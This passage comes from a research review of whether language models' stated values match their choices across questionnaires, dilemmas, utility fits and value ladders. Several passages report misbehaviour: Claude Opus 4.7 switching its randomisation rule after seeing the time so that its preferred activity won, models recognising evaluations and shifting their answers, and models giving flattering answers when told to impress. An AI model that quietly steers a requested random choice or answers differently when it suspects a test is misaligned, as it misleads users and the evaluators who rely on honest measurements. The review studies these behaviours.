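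The models' ratings predicted their choices fairly well. The researchers scored each pair 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other one and 0.5 if the ratings were tied, so guessing would average 0.5. Seventeen models gave enough usable answers, and all averaged above 0.5 in every dataset. Ten of these, all instruction-tuned, also passed the study's stricter checks, and their averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, with a median of 0.73. Of the 18 models without enough usable answers, 14 were base models.

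Ties make these averages hard to interpret. A model would score 0.73 if it gave tied ratings in half of the pairs and followed its ratings in 96% of the others, or if it never gave tied ratings and followed its ratings in 73% of the pairs.

Models also strongly preferred their own free answers to the ready-made responses. A comparison counted as +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the ready-made response in both, and 0 if its choice depended on the order. The 17 models with enough data scored between 0.51 and 0.93, with a median of 0.79. This is clear evidence of consistency, but it may not come from the models' values. The free answers include reasons, while many of the ready-made responses only name an action, and a model may favour text in its own style.

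The match was weaker for values than for individual responses. The researchers used software to label which of Schwartz's ten basic values each text supported. They then ranked the values for each model in each format and compared the rankings. They also gave the models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and conflict choices | 0.73 (median) | 17 |
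| Conflict choices and free answers | 0.50 (median) | 17 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 (median) | 17 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | 14 |

The near-zero correlation for the questionnaire can't be attributed to the format alone, because the questionnaire describes people and has no items that match the situations, so the subject changed too. The ratings and choices concern the same ready-made texts, which probably raises the correlation between them. The labels for the free answers are also uncertain. The main labelling method found no value in 47% of those answers, and human annotators who labelled 200 answers agreed only moderately. No model met the study's requirements for these value comparisons, so Chetvergov and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

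GLM-4.7 Flash's answers differed by format in one situation, apparently about a troubled marriage. The model gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons in the conflict choices. The model's free answer recommended seeing a divorce attorney and making a plan to regain control. These answers don't contradict each other, since a person could sensibly do all of these things, but a researcher who saw only one answer might draw a different conclusion about the model's priorities depending on which one it was.

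### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang compared one-line choices with longer arguments in five families of small models, using the 1,360 dilemmas in DailyDilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is labeled with values such as honesty and courage, and silence with values such as independence and privacy, from a list of 301.

For the short answers, the model simply chose an action. The researchers then used TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team video games. It treats the values behind each action as a team and raises the ratings of the winning team's members. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it most preferred. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and the researchers calculated a score for each value v:

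preference(v) = −average(position of the first argument with v / number of arguments)

If privacy first appears in the second of ten arguments in one reply and the fourth of ten in another, its score is −0.3. Scores closer to zero mean the value tends to come up earlier.

The short-answer and long-answer preferences correlated weakly at every length, though instruction tuning improved the correlation modestly. Long answers with different numbers of arguments also matched each other poorly, although those with 10 and 20 arguments were more similar to each other than to those with 5. Preferences varied more on questions from OpinionQA than on everyday dilemmas.

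Some of this mismatch must be noise, because unreliable measurements can't correlate strongly with anything. A standard approximation from psychology is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is how well a measurement would correlate with a repeat of itself. Two formats that measured the same values, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5. Nair and Wang partly tested reliability by sampling ten sets of long answers. One model, OLMo, was inconsistent across these sets, which may explain why its long answers matched its short ones so poorly. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

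A model can also answer very consistently in one format and erratically in another. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models each item of the 40-item questionnaire ten times. Mistral 7B always chose the same option for a given item, but when it answered in free text, it kept the same stance in all ten replies on only 10% of the items.

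GLM4 9B showed nearly the opposite pattern, changing its chosen option at least once on every item but keeping a consistent stance in free text on 57.5% of them. The changes in chosen option may partly reflect the scoring, which counts a move between neighbouring points on the six-point scale as a change. The free-text figures are hard to interpret because the models sometimes repeated the prompt without taking a stance. Still, Mistral's perfect repeatability in the questionnaire did not predict how consistent its free-text answers would be.

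### Questionnaires and everyday decisions

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten models' answers to the 40-item questionnaire with their decisions in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts, most of them from people seeking advice. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on these situations. Each question offered four actions that reflect different values.

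The researchers scored each of the ten values by its questionnaire rating and by how often the model chose the matching action. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.32, similar to the 0.1 to 0.3 that Shen and colleagues found between survey answers and ratings of actions. When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models to pick the action that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7% of the time, so a failure to recognise the values is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak correlation.

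In the questionnaire, though, the model rates how similar it is to a described person, while most of the posts call for advice to someone else. A person who values adventure may still advise a stranger in debt to keep a secure job. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only ten values.

The decision scores were less sensitive to wording than the questionnaire scores. Across five versions of each prompt, they varied by 2.5% of the average score, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire. Part of this difference is probably due to averaging. The questionnaire has about four items per value, while each value appears as an option in about 6,000 of the decision questions, so chance variation cancels out far more in the decision scores.

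Earlier research found a similar split between abstract and concrete questions. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave models a moral questionnaire and a set of short moral stories. The models' answers were consistent within each test but conflicted between the two. The size of such a gap can depend heavily on the test's rules. Mahajan and colleagues found that it changed when models could give neutral answers.

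*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used tasks somewhat closer to behaviour to test whether 12 instruction-tuned models' descriptions of their own personalities predicted what they did. In a card game, the model was told that some cards would lose it points and chose how many to turn over. In another task, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the question again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers checked whether it changed its answer to match.

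About 24% of the possible links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the only model clearly above chance.

The researchers analysed each model separately to test whether it took fewer risks in the runs where it described itself as more cautious. This is a strict test, because a model that always gave the same description of itself would show no link, even if the description was accurate. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether differences in self-description between models predict differences in their behaviour.

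### When stated preferences do predict choices

Stated preferences can predict choices well when both are about the same concrete things. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they described a group of friends in Los Angeles who couldn't agree on a plan, and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random.

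GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation was still 0.53 when the researchers let the model look up the exact time, which it could have used to choose at random. The correlation fell to 0.14 when they gave the model a tool that flipped a coin.

Some models used the time to suit their preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 had given a climb up Mount Baldy a score of 73 and bottle service at a nightclub a score of 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the climb, and picked the climb. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and picked the climb again. It chose the rule after seeing the time in both runs.

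This is stronger evidence than agreement between two questionnaires, because the preferences affected a task in which the user had asked the model to ignore them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at maximum reasoning effort. Their stated preferences could still be accurate, since a model that follows the instruction should choose at random regardless of its preferences.

The design made a high correlation easier to find than it was in the studies of abstract values. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so there was little noise, and the list included both ordinary activities and controversial ones, such as a hunting trip. The models may also have picked what they thought would be best for the friends. Betley and colleagues found that the models' own preferences usually explained the choices better, but they couldn't rule out the other explanation.

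In an exploratory experiment, the researchers also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is closer to a test of action than most of the evidence on whether models' values carry over to other settings. None of that evidence shows that a general answer such as "leisure is very important" would predict behaviour equally well.

### Questions that reveal what they measure

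One explanation for the mismatch is item transparency, meaning that a respondent can tell what a questionnaire item measures. For example, "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" obviously measures agreeableness. A model can recognise this and give the answer people would approve of, even if it wouldn't behave that way elsewhere.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, tested this with eight open models. They compared questionnaires with the probability of various responses to 104 everyday queries, such as requests for advice. In an earlier study, people had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking and had completed a values questionnaire. If the ratings of a response correlated with people's scores on a value, the response received that value as a tag. Song and colleagues then calculated a score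 for each value c:

score(c) = (1/|R_c|) Σ log P(r | query), summed over the responses r tagged with c

R_c is the set of responses with that tag, and |R_c| is the number of responses in the set. A value scores highly if the model assigns high probability to the responses tagged with it.

Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the probability scores were only 0.31 and 0.28. For the longer version, the correlation with the probability scores ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model.

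The questionnaire answers also looked more consistent within each value than the everyday responses did. The value that an item measured explained 53% of the variation in questionnaire scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. It explained only about 4% of the variation in the everyday responses, no more than expected by chance.

The researchers tested transparency directly by showing seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or trait, then asking whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms. The models averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 on the four questionnaires but only 0.10 on the everyday queries and responses.

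Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires mostly capture reactions to the wording of the items. The evidence for transparency is strong, but the probability scores are a doubtful standard for judging the questionnaires. If models can't detect a connection between a response and its tag, the response may barely express that value. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, although longer texts usually have lower probabilities. And the tags, as described, cover both responses that correlate positively with a value and responses that correlate negatively, which would make the scores less clear if the two were averaged together.

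Transparency also doesn't prove that an answer is insincere. The models' questionnaire profiles favoured kindness and concern for others over power, as expected if they were giving approved answers. But companies train models to be helpful, so the models may really tend to act kindly, which would produce the same profile.

### Answers meant to make a good impression

Psychologists call the tendency to give approved answers socially desirable responding. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models could shift their answers in this way. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personas with known personality traits. Each persona completed a questionnaire twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression.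 The size of the shift is:

d = average change in the trait score / standard deviation of the changes

If the second instruction raised agreeableness by 0.6 points on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 1.2. The researchers recommend avoiding questionnaires where d is above 0.5.

When rating one statement at a time, every model shifted in the approved direction on all five traits, and most exceeded that limit. To keep a model from looking good simply by agreeing with everything, the researchers then paired the same statements so that both were about equally desirable, and asked which described the persona more accurately. The shifts became much smaller, though they were still noticeable in some models.

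The pairs recovered the personas' assigned traits somewhat less accurately than the ratings did, but the correlation with the true traits mostly stayed at 0.5 or above. Part of the loss may come from having less data, since 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

This shows that models can produce a flattering profile on request, but not how much they do so by default, because a neutral carrier prompt doesn't ask them to impress anyone. The measure could even miss the problem in a study without personas. If a model already gave the most flattering answers when told to be honest, the second instruction would change little and d would be close to zero. Matched pairs could still help in studies of default values, for example by having a model choose between honesty and kindness instead of rating each separately.

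### Does recognising a test change the answers?

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is different from recognising what an item measures. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) reports that the shift Salecha and colleagues found in GPT-4's descriptions of its own personality also appeared in other models, such as Claude 3, once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being tested.

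More recent work shows that models do notice such tests. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of ethical scenarios in one conversation. A character designed to be sceptical called it a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethics. Such remarks grew stronger as the conversation went on. Each character answered each scenario only once, and the researchers present these observations as illustrative.

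*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic appeared to be better at detecting signs of evaluation. This would be a problem for value surveys, because the models most inclined to give the expected answer would also be the most likely to detect that they were being evaluated.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal representation of being tested can affect what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) identified a pattern of activity in a small Llama model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Artificially strengthening this pattern changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random changes of the same size did not. This is a better test of causation than asking a model whether it noticed it was being tested, but it doesn't measure default values.

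These studies make it plausible that recognising a test changes a model's answers about values, but they don't show how large the effect is under a neutral zero-shot prompt. Asking each question in a fresh conversation should reduce the risk, because the model sees one question instead of a long series. Some risk remains, because even a single question with numbered options and an instruction to reply with only a number looks like a survey.

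### Are people more consistent?

People's answers also differ from what they do, so a gap in a model may seem unremarkable. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, 47 Americans completed the questionnaire and each answered more than 100 of the decision questions. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their decisions was 0.41, only slightly higher than the models' 0.32. With only ten values, a difference that small could easily be chance.

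The comparison shows that a weak correlation on this test isn't unique to models. It doesn't show that models and people have the same gap between words and conduct, because the participants, like the models, only picked an action from a list and didn't have to carry it out.

Someone who values health may skip exercise because they are tired, and someone who values honesty may lie to keep a job. Such reasons don't apply to a model choosing between "A" and "B" in a hypothetical dilemma, because neither choice requires a sacrifice. If the model's choices don't match its stated values, the cause is more likely to be the format, the wording or a difference in what the two tasks require. Approval can influence both people and models, but people usually want it for social reasons, while a model may give approved answers because its training rewarded them.

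A survey of people can also be useful when it predicts individual choices poorly. It may show, for example, that people who rate security highly are more likely than others to choose the safe option. The 47 participants differed enough for a test of this kind, with correlations between their decision profiles ranging from about −0.8 to nearly 1. The ten models' decision profiles correlated with each other at 0.99 or higher. The models' questionnaire answers varied more, but there were almost no differences in their decisions for those answers to predict.

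## Do the answers reveal a stable disposition?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's default answers reflect anything lasting in the model. The answers vary more with the instruction, format and task than with a faithful rewording of the question. People who accept this can still disagree about whether the model is "stable", because they are making different claims about the model.

### What a disposition is

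A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions. Salt is soluble in water, and this is still true even though it doesn't dissolve in olive oil. Similarly, a claim that a model values leisure is incomplete until it includes the conditions. Changes in the model's answers count against the claim only if they happen under those conditions.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
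|---|---|
| The model answers "rather important" to this exact prompt | It gives other answers when the researcher repeats the prompt |
| It gives this answer to any neutral survey prompt | Its answer changes with the instruction or the order of the options |
| It treats leisure as rather important in every task | It leaves no free evenings when it plans a user's week |
| It values leisure more than another model does | The two models swap places when the conditions change |

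Suppose a model rates leisure highly in every version of the survey question but ignores it when planning someone's week. This would refute the claim that the model applies the same values in every task, but not the narrower claims about how it answers survey prompts. Narrow claims are easier to defend but less useful, since a researcher who knows only how a model answers one prompt can't predict what it will do for other users.

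A model can have a stable disposition that isn't a value. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times to one dilemma, whichever option "B" stood for, so its answer didn't depend on what the options said. A tendency is a better candidate for a value if it depends on the content of the options and appears in more than one kind of situation. The word "disposition" doesn't imply that a model is conscious or holds beliefs.

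### Four positions

Mazeika and colleagues make the strongest claim, which is that large models have coherent value systems "in a meaningful sense". They argue that these systems become more coherent as models grow and increasingly guide what models do. They reject the view that models' preferences are random or merely repeat biases in the training data.

Stephen Casper, who worked with Khan and Hadfield-Menell on the study of format effects and cultural differences, takes nearly the opposite view. He told TechCrunch that models don't have a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are "imitators deep down", according to MIT News.

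Trhlik and colleagues describe a model as having a "context-indexed family of stances". They think researchers can measure its preferences, but only for the task used to elicit them. Didenko and colleagues defend comparisons between models because the models' ranking stays largely the same under changes that shift their scores. They warn against interpreting a score without considering the conditions that produced it.

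The last two positions are compatible, because every model's answers could shift with the task while the models kept the same order. The claim about imitation is ambiguous. If it is only about where the answers come from, it is plausible, since models learn from text that people wrote, but tendencies picked up by imitation can still last, as accents do. If it also means that the answers follow no settled pattern, as Casper's remark suggests, then coherent answers would count against it.

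However, coherent answers wouldn't prove that a model has values of its own, because models in *Do LLMs have consistent values?* produced coherent profiles when the prompt named a value for them to hold.

### The case for coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models, 18 open and five proprietary. The models chose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers fitted a utility for each outcome using about 9,000 pairs, with 20 choices per pair, then checked whether those utilities predicted the model's choices on other pairs. The table compares GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that answered "A" or "B" at random.

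| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of choices for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Correct predictions on other pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |

The random respondent scores above 50% in the first row because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The second row is the important one because, if GPT-4o's choices had no common order, utilities fitted to some pairs wouldn't predict its choices on the others.

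The researchers also looked for preference cycles, in which a model prefers a car to a parrot, the parrot to a mug, and the mug to the car. No set of utilities can produce a cycle, because the car would have to rank both above and below the mug. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and the researchers reported a probability below 1% for the largest ones.

Other results followed the same trend. Across models, the accuracy of the utilities correlated at about 0.76 with scores on the exam benchmark MMLU, the researchers' measure of scale. More capable models also came closer to treating a gamble as worth the average of its outcomes, so that the utility of a 50% chance of $100 was nearer to halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest utility. This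 is some evidence that the utilities apply outside the A-or-B format, though Llama 3.1 8B named that option only 36.6% of the time.

To check robustness, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions in six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and inserted long software logs before each question. The utilities stayed highly correlated in every test. The correlation stayed above 0.99 when they changed the temperature, which mattered less than the number of samples.

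These checks make it unlikely that the utilities depend on one exact prompt. But the extreme outcomes on the list help keep the correlations high. The software logs were also unrelated to the choice, so adding them tested whether irrelevant text disturbs the answers. Trhlik and colleagues tested the model on a different task and found larger changes.

Unlike Won and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues think a model that chooses the same letter in both orders is expressing indifference when the prompt gives it no other way to do so. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose according to the content when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. This fits their explanation, but also fits a slight preference for "A" that decides only close calls. In either case, counting such answers as 50–50 is reasonable. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same letter in both orders much more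 often through its subscription software than through the developer interface, which is harder to explain as indifference because the indifference would have to depend on the connection.

### Testing coherence with value ladders

*Incoherent Values?*, written mostly by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT), argues that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices on pairs they had left out of the fit, but the fit already included every outcome in those pairs. The MINT study tested whether a preference extends to new versions of an outcome.

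The researchers took outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "value ladder" with seven steps. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was better than the one below. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

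Each step then competed with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. The models chose 20 times per pair at T = 0, half in each order. If pₜ is the share of choices for step t over a given alternative, coherent preferences should satisfy:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Making the happiness more intense should never make the model less likely to choose it over the alligator. GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose it at two steps on the same ladder, from mild to ordinary happiness and from very intense happiness to the most intense. If a model prefers ordinary to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to ordinary happiness, its preferences form a cycle.

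When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with the fixed alternatives instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never declined. The table gives this percentage for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
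| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. The researchers suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

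The 59.5% pass rate is better than it looks, because each sequence has six steps up and a single decline is enough to fail it. If declines were independent and had an 8% chance at each step, about 61% of sequences would pass. A decline also isn't a cycle unless the share crosses 50%. A model that chooses mild happiness over the alligator 95% of the time and ordinary happiness over it 90% of the time fails the test, although it prefers happiness in both cases.

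The test can also overstate a model's coherence. A model that always chose the alligator would pass, because it would choose the alternative 0% of the time at every step of the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, but on average it chose the alternative barely more often at the top of the ladder than at the bottom. Its high score may therefore come partly from comparisons in which better versions of the alternative did not change its choices.

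The base version of GLM-4.5 has the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers take this as strong support for the idea that a base model contains many possible characters, from which later training selects. But they scored this model from its token probabilities instead of its written answers. If those probabilities were unrounded, a decline from 0.612 to 0.611 would count as a failure, while the other models' rounded shares would often be tied. The different scoring methods may therefore explain part of the gap between the base model and the others.

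The ladders undermine the earlier result less than the paper's title suggests. For about 95% of ladders, knowing the step improved predictions of the model's choices on held-out comparisons, so the models did respond to the better versions. Both studies found a broad order of preferences, with errors. These errors matter little for the claim that a model usually prefers saving a life to receiving a mug, but they are a serious problem for calculating an exact exchange rate between the two.

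The disagreement about scale is also unresolved. Mazeika and colleagues compared older models that varied greatly in ability and measured how well utilities predicted their choices. The MINT study used mostly newer models and a stricter measure. Its results show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more coherent, but they don't refute the earlier trend.

### Are only the differences between models stable?

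GYROval, the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, tests whether models keep the same ranking under different conditions, even if their scores change. Its 224 short scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour.

Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action, which represent opposite ends of one of two scales. The scales come from research based on the World Values Survey and run from sacred to secular values and from obedience to emancipation (autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice). A model's score on a scale is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end.

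Twenty models answered the scenarios in English at T = 0, with at least 30 answers per scenario. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English version at the temperature their provider recommends. The table shows how similar the models' rankings were between conditions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| What changed | Obedience–emancipation | Sacred–secular |
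|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The lower two rows need a different standard because each theme and role has its own scenarios, and even perfectly stable models would change rank somewhat when the questions changed. The researchers estimated that such models would reach 0.69 and 0.44 between themes, and 0.80 and 0.56 between roles. Compared with these figures, the rankings were fairly stable between themes but less stable between roles, especially on the sacred–secular scale.

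The scores varied much more than the rankings for temperature and language would suggest. Across all models, an average of 80% of answers were at the secular or emancipative end when the models judged someone else's behaviour, compared with 57% when they acted as agents. Scores varied almost as much by theme, from 55% for science to 76% for family. A model could therefore score more than 20 points higher just because a test contained more scenarios of one kind.

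Some models were far more sensitive to their role than others. On the emancipation scale, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 7 points between roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46, so the ranking was stable only at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipation scale, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the other. The claim that differences between models are stable holds for models that are far apart, but much less for those in the middle.

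Temperature had the smallest effect and did not change any model's score by a statistically significant amount. Each score is an average over 112 scenarios, though, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. Language had a slightly larger effect. In Russian, ten of the eleven models moved towards the emancipative end, but the average change was only about 3 points, and no single model's change was significant after correcting for the number of tests. An earlier study by the same group had found that language often changed answers more than the choice of model did. The researchers think the short attitude questions in that study were more sensitive to language than their new scenarios.

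A weakness in the benchmark could produce stable rankings even without stable values. The two options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5% of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify. The published file has 225 rows, one of which is a duplicate. The second option was also slightly longer and more hedged.

Suppose a model has no relevant values but picks the second option 70% of the time. It would score about 67% on the classified scenarios, since 0.915 × 0.70 + 0.085 × 0.30 = 0.666. A similar model that picks the second option 60% of the time would score about 58%. The first model would seem more secular and emancipative than the other at every temperature and in both languages, because the order of the options never changed.

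A pilot test found no substantial order effects, but the surviving records don't give the number of scenarios or models it covered. A pure preference for the second option wouldn't explain why scores changed so much between roles, so the answers must depend partly on the content. The researchers don't know how much of the ranking comes from position and plan to repeat the test in both orders.

The study also used only one prompt and didn't reword it. It is therefore evidence that rankings are stable across temperatures and languages, but not across the wordings and option orders that caused the largest changes in other research. Moore and colleagues' finding that large models answer paraphrases consistently is encouraging, but it applies more to rewording the questions than to rewording the instruction.

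### Do values persist when the prompt pushes against them?

Two papers from the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics seem to contradict each other. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) gave models many random personas. Some values, especially fairness and harm avoidance, stayed skewed in one direction whatever the persona. If the persona fully determined the answers, they should have varied as widely as those of different people. The researchers call this persistence "inertia" and see it as a sign of strong built-in preferences.

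Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, found by contrast that value rankings weren't stable. They tried to change the values of eight models from three families with six kinds of prompt: direct instructions, scoring rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios had the strongest effect, and the rankings of large models were much easier to change than those of small ones.

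Both results can be true because a model can keep rating a value highly while that value's rank changes. Suppose a model rates avoiding harm 5.6 out of 6, fairness 5.4 and achievement 4.0. After a persuasive prompt, the ratings are 4.9, 5.2 and 5.0. Avoiding harm has fallen from first place to last but is still rated far above the midpoint of 3.5. Lee and colleagues would find a persistent skew in these numbers, and Tang and colleagues would find an unstable ranking.

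The prompts also had different purposes. A random persona may have little to do with fairness, while Tang and colleagues designed their prompts to change values. But both studies used personas, and they still disagree to some extent about how much effect a persona can have. Settling that would require a comparison using the same personas, models and scores.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences. This is compatible with larger models being easier to shift, because they are also generally better at following instructions. A model that adopts whatever value the prompt specifies, and then applies it consistently, is both coherent and easy to change. Such a model can still have default values, but a default that disappears under light pressure is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do when users supply their own instructions and arguments.

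In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how consistent models' answers were without trying to change them, though they measured personality instead of values. Using their PERSIST framework, they gave 25 open models two standard questionnaires, one about traits such as narcissism. They used 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question, mostly at T = 0, and collected more than two million answers.

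Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for answers to the same question on a five-point scale. Answers were about as unstable when the researchers rewrote the questionnaires to suit language models, so odd questions about human feelings weren't the only cause.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. The standard deviation of 0.3 is weak support for such a general conclusion. A model that answers "4" in 90% of runs and "5" in the other 10% has exactly that standard deviation, and few people would call its personality unstable. The models also usually answered all the questions in one conversation, so reordering the questions changed which earlier answers could influence each later one. Asking each question in a separate conversation could give more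 consistent results.

Reasoning made the models' answers more variable in PERSIST, but it made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent on the value ladders. PERSIST compared answers to the same question across runs, whereas the ladder study compared a model's choices on related outcomes at a fixed setting. PERSIST also ran its reasoning tests at T = 0.6, where each run can produce a different argument. Didenko and colleagues tested reasoning with five models and found that 90% to 97% of answers stayed the same.

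### What evidence would separate the positions?

The positions differ more in what they predict about new situations than about repeated questions. Someone who thinks models imitate one consistent character also expects the same kind of question to get the same answer, so more tests of that stability won't settle the dispute. If a model has a general value system, utilities from a neutral prompt should predict its choices in tasks very unlike a survey. If its preferences are specific to each context, its choices in one news-writing task should predict its choices in other news-writing tasks better than in vlogs. If only the differences between models are stable, the neutral prompt should predict which of two models will favour leisure more, but not how strongly either will favour it.

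The existing results are mixed. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* used a set of 43,960 chat questions, each of which lets a model express two different values. The researchers ranked each model's values, and these rankings sometimes predicted its behaviour on other questions unrelated to safety, but not consistently. In the STONIC study, value rankings from different formats matched only partly.

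A failed prediction may mean that the model's beliefs changed, not its values. To separate the two, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely it considers the possible facts and what it would decide. They then calculate how bad it would have to consider each outcome for its decisions to make sense.

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected harm, missing the disease must be more than four times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, because 0.2 times the first harm has to exceed 0.8 times the second. If the model then advises against treating a similar patient with a 30% chance, the same ratio must be below about 2.3. No single ratio fits both decisions. If one set of weights for different outcomes fit hundreds of decisions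 in different tasks, that would be much better evidence for a coherent goal than matching questionnaire answers.

Trhlik and colleagues left open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. To help answer this, a researcher could tell the model in every context that the reader has no preference, or state the same preference each time. If the model's answers no longer differed between a news article and a vlog, the earlier differences probably came from guesses about the reader. If the answers still differed, the task itself would be a more likely cause.

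Researchers can also look inside a model, for example with a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to predict something from the model's internal numbers as it processes a text. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal response to that outcome. The probes performed little better than chance in a Llama model with one billion parameters, but in one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The large model's internal numbers therefore contain information about how it ranks outcomes before it has to pick a letter.

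However, a probe can't show whose preference it has found. A model that writes convincing fiction has to represent what its characters want, and one trained on human text probably represents how good most people would consider an outcome. Either representation could predict the model's choices without being the model's own value. A useful test would include outcomes that the model ranks differently from most people and from the personas it can play, to see whose ranking the probe matches.

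Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Didenko and colleagues examined four small open models for a "value direction", the average difference in internal activity between scenarios where a model chose one option and those where it chose the other. Adding this direction to the model's activity reversed between 50% and 100% of its choices, depending on the model and scale.

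The direction can control the answers, but it may not represent a value. The secular or emancipative option nearly always came second, so the direction could mean "choose the second option". In three of the four models, the intervention already had its full effect at the input layer, before the model had processed the scenario in any depth. The researchers also set aside 40 control scenarios but didn't examine the models' internal activity on them, so they couldn't test whether the direction was specific to values.

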